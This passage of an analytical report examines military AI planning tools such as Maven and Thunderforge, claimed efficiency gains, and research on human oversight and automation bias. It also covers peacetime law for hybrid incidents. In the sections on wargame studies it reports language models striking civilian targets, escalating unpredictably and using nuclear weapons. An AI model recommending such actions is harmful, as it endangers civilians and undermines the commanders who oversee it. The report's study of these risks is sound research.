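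Thunderforge is more clearly about drafting plans. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead this prototype project, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). It combines Scale AI's software agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own) with a data platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would draft plans, play out courses of action in simulated wargames and help allocate resources across a theatre. The first users were the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

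In May 2025 the Indo-Pacific command was about to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, a tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy. A senior command official told Defense One (2025) that this was the first time the command had used online AI tools this way. These accounts concern planning for war, and none describes sabotage or a damaged cable.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) describes an imagined crisis in the Estonian border town of Narva, in which Russia uses sabotage, cyber operations and disinformation to keep NATO confused until Russia has seized territory. Scale AI, which sells AI agents, proposes using them to reconcile the conflicting reports, and to test plans and keep them up to date. The paper acknowledges that European defence ministries have experimented heavily with language models but that few of the trials have led to operational systems. Scale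 AI argues that this is because the models helped with writing, which is rarely the bottleneck, and that agents can speed up the slower work of making sense of events and coordinating the response. But agents cannot do much to speed up the criminal investigation or the political agreement between allies, which are among the slowest parts of a hybrid case.

Agent Network, a newer American project that the Department of War announced in June 2026, looks closer to what a watch officer needs. Its agents both warn and draft, continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and turning what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department presents it mainly as a targeting tool, however, and says that it does not select or strike targets by itself. Its users include the American command for Europe. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within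 seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The US Army is also testing an experimental planner, COA-GPT, with soldiers, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026).

The German army wanted an advisory tool but had not chosen one by March 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, had seen Ukrainian software that uses four years of data to work out how the enemy behaved in similar situations and recommends countermeasures. Siebold reports in *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* that Freuding wanted to train a German tool on data from Ukraine and from German exercises, and that soldiers would keep making the decisions. Freuding preferred to get a tool running quickly and did not rule out a European or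 an American product.

Such a tool might do well in a war like the one in Ukraine. It would probably be of little help with a petrol bomb in a German warehouse, because front-line fighting involves nothing like a courier recruited on Telegram. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ greatly from their training data.

The Danish company Systematic demonstrated AI for intelligence analysis and operational planning at NATO headquarters in June 2026. The AI runs inside SitaWare, command software that the company says more than 50 countries use. That figure covers the basic software, and the demonstration doesn't show that Denmark or anyone else relies on the AI functions in operations.

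| System | Documented status | Warns, drafts or assigns? | Use against hybrid incidents in the accounts cited here |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven | Accredited for missions, used in exercises | Shared picture; works with language models; no account of assigning forces | None |
| Thunderforge | Prototype, used in planning and an exercise | Drafts and compares plans; meant to help allocate resources | None; Scale AI proposes using agents for this |
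| Agent Network | Announced in June 2026 | Warns and drafts options | None |
| German army's tool | No product chosen by March 2026 | Would recommend countermeasures | None |
| SitaWare's AI functions | Demonstrated to NATO | Supports analysis and planning | None |

### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

Supporters of these platforms often mention that 20 people with Maven can do targeting work that once took 2,000. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It states that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

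Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They studied how the army built Maven and deliberately left out operational details. They do not define "performance", so readers can't tell whether the two groups handled the same number of targets in the same time with equally few mistakes. CSIS links the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022.

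The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. In 2003 the enemy was moving, reports were confused and mistakes killed people. Satellites, networks, weapons and much else also changed over the following two decades. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven for the exercises, and their engineers worked alongside the soldiers, so it is unclear who counts as staff.

Some of the gain is surely real, since officers used to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in 2026 that staff had spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software had done all the collecting, 60 of the 2,000 people could have done the analysis. Cutting the number to 20 would also require the analysis to become three times as fast. Cukor's percentages are a recollection rather than a measurement, but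 they suggest that very large staff savings are possible without sophisticated machine reasoning.

The army's leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. With 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. This shows that the system works at scale in a war, but not how many of the targets were right. A headquarters facing sabotage also usually has a handful of unusual decisions to make rather than 1,000 similar ones.

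### What Thunderforge's 36% measures

The second claim is more modest and rests on a better study design. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36% but gives no method. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item promoting the same company's e-book, reports that an unnamed defence research organisation compared planning teams that used AI with control groups. The teams with AI completed mission analysis 36% faster, and their work was at least as good.

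Mission analysis is only the part of planning in which the staff work out what the task requires and what limits apply. Most of the drafting and comparing of options comes later. If mission analysis takes 30% of the planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by about 11%. If the 36% is instead an increase in speed, mission analysis takes only 26% less time.

The control groups are a strength, and the claim of equal quality addresses an obvious concern. But outsiders cannot judge whether the difference was more than chance without knowing the number of teams, the tasks and the spread of the results.

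The U.S. Air Force has published a more detailed comparison from an experiment called DASH 3, in which AI systems and human staff drafted courses of action for air battles. The AI systems took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for the staff. Of the best system's options, 97% were viable, compared with 48% of the staff's. These results are impressive, but comparing the best of several systems with ordinary human results favors the software. The results also may not carry over to hybrid threats, because an air battle has clearer rules than a sabotage campaign.

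Saving 18 minutes can matter at sea, because an anchor dragged at the speed of the *Eagle S* covers about four kilometres of seabed in that time. But the saving helps only if drafting delays the response, and in the *Eagle S* case the authorities also had to find out whether the anchor was down. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that some early results in the American services have not lived up to the hype.

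### Why planning air missions takes 72 hours

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied where the time goes when American headquarters plan a day of air missions. The process officially takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates back to the Vietnam War. They recall how much the delay frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

| Hours before the flights | What the staff do | What software could do |
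|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into guidance | Not examined |
| 60 to 36 | Choose and rank the targets | Keep one current list instead of many spreadsheets |
| 48 to 18 | Match weapons to targets, then assign and schedule aircraft | Gather data for the matching; calculate the schedule |
| 18 to 12 | Write the orders, down to radio frequencies and refuelling points | Generate the orders, with versions for partner countries |

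Some stages overlap, and the finished order goes out 12 hours before the first flight. Software could write the order almost automatically and calculate an assignment of aircraft in minutes. The staff would still have to review and adjust the assignment, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect this stage to take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. If it took three hours and nothing else changed, the whole cycle would still last 57 to 63 hours. They do not expect software to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably, because these tasks need experienced people.

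The larger benefit may be flexibility, because a computer can quickly work through late changes to the plan. The list of targets closes 36 hours before the flights, and adding one after that can force changes to aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. The legal adviser's ban on one helicopter had the same effect on a small scale, changing the orders of three units. At present the staff keep a few aircraft on alert for surprises, and a headquarters that plans its reconnaissance flights through this cycle would need one of them to look at a suspicious ship the same day.

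These savings are only estimates, and they depend on access to data, which the study found to be the main obstacle. In one of its examples, a target requires a certain missile. The software finds two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but it cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to fire that missile unless somebody has entered their records. Otherwise an officer must contact the squadron before the calculation can continue.

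The units that hold such data fear that others will misunderstand it or find errors in it. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing 20 years ago. The armed forces have since made good progress in sharing intelligence and unit positions, but little in sharing data on stocks, repairs and crew qualifications. At nearly every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco contacted, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system.

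The response to a hybrid incident depends on equally mundane details, such as whether the helicopter crew on duty is trained to lower people onto a ship at night, or whether the bomb disposal team has a working robot. A fluent draft can hide that nobody has checked them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore favour using language models for narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of an order that partner countries may see, over one large agent that does everything. This is close to the opposite of Scale AI's advice. The two positions could be reconciled if agents proved reliable at finding the missing data, but an agent has no more access than any other program to data that a squadron keeps in a private spreadsheet.

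### Testing what language models recommend

Drafting options quickly is of little use if the drafts are unlawful or reckless. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models played countries in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions to check for regional bias. Each crisis lasted several turns, and in each turn the models chose from a fixed list of actions.

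Drinkall counted how often the models attacked civilian targets, which are illegal to attack under the law of armed conflict, and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. He also scored each strike by the civilian casualties it would probably cause, and recorded the average and highest scores.

All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty score of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for a headquarters also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The nearly fourfold difference in civilian strikes supports this, at least for off-the-shelf models.

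The average casualty score across the models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of civilian harm as the game went on. But the crises also became more violent, and a human player might have hit harder targets in the late turns too. The two explanations are difficult to separate without human players in the same scenarios.

The results are somewhat relevant to systems in service, because NATO's Maven supports Meta's models. NATO does not say which versions it uses or how it has adapted them. Scale AI has also adapted a Llama model for military planning under the name Defense Llama. Such training could make a model more or less careful.

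Drinkall's benchmark checks compliance with the law of armed conflict, but most hybrid incidents happen in peacetime, when much stricter limits on force apply. A model could avoid every civilian target in the benchmark and still advise a captain to board a foreign ship when the captain has no legal power to do so.

### Escalation in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment on escalation. Eight simulated countries, all played by the same model, interacted over 14 days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even from the neutral start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a base version of GPT-4 without the usual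 safety training, which a headquarters would be unlikely to use. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because all five models are out of date.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. This is one of the few studies with a human baseline, without which a model's high rate of escalation is hard to interpret.

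Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. All seven varied their advice by country, often recommending more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. A planner who asks such a model how Russia will respond to a boarding might therefore get too mild a prediction, although the study measured advice, not forecasts.

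Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, which matters for a headquarters because nearly every request there has one. However, the scenarios were built around nuclear confrontation, and a model that uses a nuclear weapon in such a game might still give measured advice about a hybrid incident such as a broken cable.

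### How much the simulations predict

Critics can reasonably object that simulations using older models predict little about supervised use. None of the models in these experiments is among the leading ones today. Drinkall distinguishes between chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents that act on their own. The simulations mostly test agents, while a headquarters would use the other two. A real staff could reject a bad draft, and the model would have access to the rules of engagement. A model may also treat a fictional crisis as a game in which bold moves make a better story. Drinkall accepts part of this objection. He presents his study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how adapted military systems will behave.

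The objection is right that the 16.7% and 66.7% rates do not show how often NATO's software would propose an unlawful strike. It is weaker against the general worry. Models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all escalated in at least some conditions, so newer versions have not obviously solved the problem. Supervision also works only on what the staff can see. If a model drafts three options that all involve boarding the ship, a careful commander may choose the best of them without noticing that the list omits following the ship at a distance.

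A better test would use the model in its intended role. Researchers could randomly assign staff teams to work with or without the actual system and give them all the same hybrid incidents, including some that involve only accidents or harmless ships. Judges who did not know which teams had used AI would then score the plans for legality, the amount of force and the units left in reserve. The researchers would also plant some bad drafts and record how many the officers caught.

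Such a test would have to be fairly large. If 20% of the plans from unaided teams were unlawful or excessive, researchers would need about 290 plans from each group to detect an increase to 30% by the usual statistical standards. They would need more if each team produced several plans, because a team tends to repeat its mistakes. At ten incidents a day, each group would work for at least 29 days. That is a large commitment, but a plausible one for an alliance that already runs large exercises, and the reported Thunderforge test shows that control groups are feasible in military planning.

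The result would apply only to the version of the model tested. A platform that accepts any model lets NATO replace one quickly, and the new model may fail in different cases. The researchers could rerun the incidents automatically to see how the drafts had changed, but they would need human participants again to find out whether officers still caught the bad ones.

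## How far commanders check what the software recommends

An officer can approve a recommended deployment with one click, whether or not anyone has checked it. Armed forces usually respond to concerns about bad recommendations by promising that a person will make the final decision, but this safeguard depends largely on what that person is able to do.

### What a real check needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise an error, be in control of their own conduct (which exhaustion can prevent) and be motivated to do the job properly.

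A duty officer whose screen recommends sending the helicopter to a slow ship needs five things to check that recommendation and, if necessary, refuse it. The officer needs time to read the draft and make a call before the ship reaches the next cable, and evidence that does not come from the software. The officer also needs the competence to notice, for example, that the crew on duty has no training in lowering people onto a deck at night. Finally, the officer must have the authority to refuse, and refusing must be no harder than agreeing. If approval takes a click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior, tired officers will learn to approve.

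Faas, Kerstan and their team held workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Human control can take several forms, and "a human in the loop" may refer to any of them.

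Requiring an officer to approve each recommendation suits decisions that are few and costly, such as launching a crewed helicopter. When there are many requests, officers start approving them out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with poorly explained error messages until the operator pressed "P" to proceed. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one case, an operator kept restarting the machine and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

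If an officer only supervises, the software acts unless the officer stops it. The Patriot air defence system can work this way. Its manufacturer describes "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The speed of incoming missiles is a good reason for this design, but the override is useful only if the officer understands what the system is doing. John Hawley, an army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote after the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, Breaking Defense reported in 2017.

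A commander can also set limits beforehand. The software might be allowed to redirect surveillance drones within one patrol area, but never to move a crewed unit or commit the last reserve helicopter. The commander can work out these limits with the legal adviser during the day, but they cover only situations that someone foresaw.

A headquarters can combine all three. It could give the software limited freedom with drones, have an analyst supervise the automatic suspension of computer accounts, and require an officer to approve every assignment of a ship, helicopter or platoon. The officer would then concentrate on the decisions where a mistake leaves a site uncovered.

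### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer who sends the helicopter to the wrong ship because the software recommends it commits an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when nobody acts because the software gave no alert. In the *Fitburg* case, software that looked for a sudden loss of speed would probably have given no alert, and a watch officer who relied on it would have had no reason to look at the ship.

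Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation even when it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

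Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute part of the contrast between Patriot and AEGIS to the organisations that used them. The US Army's training and procedures favoured relying on the system, while the Navy's favoured human judgement. A headquarters' own rules can therefore make commanders more likely to trust the software too much or too little.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

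Each participant judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, using the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and in the harder rounds part of the aircraft was hidden. After they answered, an adviser gave an opinion and they could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random. Some rounds had no advice.

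| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main comparison) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
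| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the same easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of rates for changing an answer and does not reconcile them, but in both, the cadets switched little more than half as often as the public. About half of the advice was wrong, so the 8.3% figure, which adjusts for differences between the groups, is a better guide than the 3.9% figure to what happens when the software errs.

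Kahn and colleagues count the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets' training did not reduce it. However, the 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about 44% of those rounds had an AI adviser, which gives about 520 rounds. The calculation uses 516, so it seems to include the many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower than 44%.

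The finding on automation bias is more solid, although military training may not be the cause. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets in 2025. The public also did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. However, fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered to take part.

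This task differs greatly from force allocation. Anyone who looked closely at the easier pictures could find the right answer, but a commander cannot look up the chance of another incident tonight. The cadets were in their early twenties, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. They also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas some platforms open with a recommended plan. The experiment could not measure errors of omission. It supports the modest conclusion that future officers do not automatically defer to a machine.

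### A screen with one recommended deployment

A platform can also weaken the check by limiting what the officer may choose. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people recruited online, who watched videos of a delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI assistant blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had experienced a failure before they answered questions about responsibility.

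Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and knew less about the situation. There was no significant difference between two, four and six actions. The group with one action decided faster and more accurately, but this was almost inevitable because the only available action was always correct in the first nine emergencies. Participants with two actions were no more accurate than those with six.

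Participants could always reject everything, yet they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone. A screen that lets a commander only approve or reject one recommended deployment offers a similar pseudo-choice if rejecting it leaves the commander with no plan. Adding a second real option may be enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, but adding variants of the same deployment would not help. For the ship over the cable, the screen could show "send the helicopter" beside "send the patrol ship and hold the helicopter", and list the sites that each option would leave uncovered.

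The participants were not drone experts, and no real drone crashed. A captain whose career depends on the outcome might feel responsible whatever the screen looks like. The experiment also measured only how responsible people felt, and a court or inquiry would judge responsibility by its own standards.

### Whether AI erodes command judgement

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, by Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), raises the longer-term worry that relying on software could weaken officers' judgement. It draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that a commander needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own judgements. If software interprets the situation and officers mostly agree with it, they get less practice and the ability declines.

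Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn that headquarters using similar models may all miss the same deception, and that political choices, such as how much a cable is worth, can be hidden in the software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that tools which relieve an overloaded mind also encourage people to hand over judgements they should keep.

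Supporters of the software can reply that unaided staffs also make many mistakes, particularly under a heavy workload. The crew of the *Vincennes* did worse than their machine. In the DASH 3 planning experiment, 48% of the staff's options were viable, compared with 97% for the best AI system. A reviewer would have had to catch about 97% of the staff's bad options for the remaining ones to be as reliable as the AI system's unreviewed output. On these numbers, even a commander who approves everything would do better with the software.

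These numbers make the software look more reliable than it was in an earlier round, DASH 2. In that round, the AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the AI's options would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The general who described the results said the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. If checking each option took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write their three. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* explains that the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather and that people introduced its effects by hand. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence of how often the software makes the kind of error found in DASH 2.

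The evidence on the other side is also mixed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept between 60% and 80% of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets accepted about 8%, and trained sonar operators in a US Navy experiment accepted between 21% and 27% of an aid's wrong cues. Radiologists came much closer to the 60–80% range. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Rates of deference evidently vary, and a good early record may raise them most.

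None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether judgement declines. As a historical parallel, Babick writes in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that satellite navigation degraded the US Navy's skill at navigating by the stars within a generation, and that the Navy is still trying to recover it. Babick is a retired naval officer who works for an AI company, so he has no obvious interest in exaggerating this risk. The parallel is imperfect, though, because navigation is a narrower skill than command.

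The evidence that software helps in the short term is stronger than the evidence that it does harm in the long term. Still, a tool might improve an officer's plan today and leave that officer less able to plan without it in five years. To find out, an armed force could randomly assign some watch teams to work without the software for one week in every month, then test all the teams unaided after a year or two.

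### Measures that might improve checking

Designers and trainers have several remedies to choose from. Few have evidence from military users, and what exists is mostly indirect.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment close to force allocation, in which participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Explaining how the adviser had reached its recommendation helped them judge when to follow it, but showing its confidence, the most obvious aid, did not. Australian defence specialists advised on the displays, though another experiment with this type of task, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested 73 undergraduates rather than commanders. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit from explanations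 and at least one found that they made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. But in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to a system labelled as well tested would make sense in a headquarters only if the labels there were accurate.

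An officer can use a list of missing data to work out whom to call. If the screen shows that the crew roster is 14 hours old, the officer can find out with one phone call whether the helicopter has a crew. Babick wants sailors to ask what a system left out of its analysis. This is good advice, though it is based on experience rather than a trial.

Withholding the recommendation altogether would force officers to think for themselves, but it could make their decisions slower and less accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people managing simulated vehicles decided faster and more accurately with recommendations. Without one, they seemed to examine the extra information more closely, but this did not improve their decisions.

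Having people record their own judgement before they see the software's is more promising. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom problems before or after seeing AI advice. Those who judged first had about 60% lower odds of copying misleading advice completely. If half of the others copied it, about 29% of this group would. With good advice, the group that judged first did slightly worse. That difference could have been chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The cadets also answered first and rarely followed wrong advice, but no group of cadets saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

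*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, which suggests that adding a second reviewer may not be enough. Two people who look at the same screen can easily make the same mistake. A reviewer who works from the original reports, without seeing the recommendation, would be closer to the independent second check that ship detection needs. The same research found that people did better when trainers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another flight simulation, making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias.

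Instructors could train officers to check recommendations by planting errors in exercises. For example, they could include a draft that relies on a helicopter under repair, then show the officers afterwards what they had missed. The experiments with cadets, teachers and radiologists all used wrong advice only to measure how people responded, so the training benefit is a reasonable guess. Henley (2026) reports that the US Air Force was still running DASH experiments in September 2026, and these would be a convenient place to try the method.

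Both Babick and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend keeping manual methods in use. A headquarters would need drills without the system even if its staff's judgement never declined, because an opponent who damages cables and breaks into networks may also cut off the command platform. Staff who practise on paper twice a year will at least learn which phone numbers are stored only in the software.

### False alarms, night watches and pressure to act

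A hybrid incident usually allows more time for checking than a missile attack. A Patriot crew may have seconds, while a duty officer tracking a slow ship may have an hour. The officer can write down an independent judgement in a few minutes and call the cable's owner in a few more. The time that software saves on drafting can go to these checks, unless superiors demand faster decisions instead.

At the warning stage, the main danger is probably the opposite one, that officers ignore the software because real attacks are rare. In the earlier example, with about 200 false alarms for every real one, an officer who dismisses every alert is right more than 99% of the time, and each harmless ship reinforces the habit. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite an experiment with simulated drones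 in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system with many false alarms. A platform can help by separating routine flags from the few that independent evidence supports, such as a cable fault under a slow ship.

Smith and colleagues' own experiment is the most relevant to night watches. Thirty-six trained military personnel searched sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects during more than 24 hours without sleep, once without an aid that marked possible targets and three times with it. While rested, they found about 79% of the targets with or without the aid. With the aid, they found as many at one and seven in the morning. However, by the last session they had become more confident in their false alarms and trusted the aid less.

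In real searches, such confidence ratings help determine which ships or divers go to look. A tired analyst may find suspicious objects as reliably as a fresh one but be more confident when mistaking a rock for one, which could send a patrol vessel out needlessly. The experiment had no night session without the aid, so its results cannot be used to tell whether the aid protected anyone from fatigue. According to Babick, sailors on American destroyers often alternate six hours of watch with six hours of rest for weeks. A headquarters could at least record how long the analyst had been awake and ask someone from the next shift to rate doubtful objects again before sending a scarce unit.

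Commanders also face pressure to be seen to act. After a cable breaks, ministers and journalists can see a frigate at sea but not a helicopter held in reserve. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This tendency might not protect an officer whose job is to respond, especially one who overruled a recommendation to send help. In the worked example, holding the helicopter back had the better expected result, but if the cable then broke, waiting would still look like a mistake. The commander can reduce this pressure by agreeing with the ministry beforehand on the size of the reserve, and by recording the reasons for holding a unit back before anyone knows how the incident ends.

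## When armed forces may lawfully act in peacetime

Before sending a unit, a commander needs to know what it may legally do when it arrives. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy forces and military targets without first trying to arrest anyone, but it applies only once an armed conflict exists. Under the usual definition, from the *Tadić* decision (1995) of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that requires either armed force between states or prolonged armed violence involving an organised armed group. A dragged anchor, a hacked port or a warehouse fire set by someone recruited on Telegram usually meets neither test. The person responsible is then a criminal suspect, and soldiers have only the powers that peacetime law gives them.

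### The rules that apply instead

Domestic law comes first. It defines sabotage as a crime, assigns the investigation to an authority and sets the terms on which soldiers may help.

Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, force that may kill must be "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as protecting someone from violence or making a lawful arrest. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to British soldiers who had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers had been briefed that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the car held no bomb and none of them carried a detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the briefing, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had broken the Convention, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility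 that their intelligence was wrong. A command platform could repeat this error if something an analyst judged only possible reaches the patrol as fact.

The law of the sea governs foreign ships. Between states, the main rule is sovereignty, which bars one country from sending police or soldiers to act on another's territory without consent. A state that suffers a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must normally ask the responsible state to stop before taking countermeasures. It must aim them at that state, keep them proportionate to the injury and end them when the breach ends. Countermeasures may not involve force, so they cannot justify firing on a ship.

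### What would make an incident an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to use force in self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved this term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects", but no fixed number of deaths or amount of financial damage marks the threshold.

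The *Eagle S* case gives some idea of how far a cable incident may fall below the threshold of an armed attack. The Helsinki District Court assessed the harm from five damaged cables under Finnish criminal law. It found the disruption to telecommunications relatively minor. At worst, losing the power cable could plausibly have caused higher prices and outages of a few hours, and even that would have required other serious faults at the same time. Harm on this scale would be hard to present as an armed attack even if a state had ordered it. The argument would be much stronger if a state ordered the bombing of a full passenger train and many people died.

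Some governments argue that a series of small attacks can together count as an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice considered several incidents cumulatively but did not find that they amounted to an armed attack on the United States. The case also shows how much evidence attribution can require. American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged an American warship. The judges called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept the American justification.

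Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets any NATO member call for consultations when it believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. Poland did so on 10 September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace, and Estonia did so nine days later, after Russian fighter jets entered its airspace. The members must then consult, but Article 4 does not oblige them to send forces or other aid.

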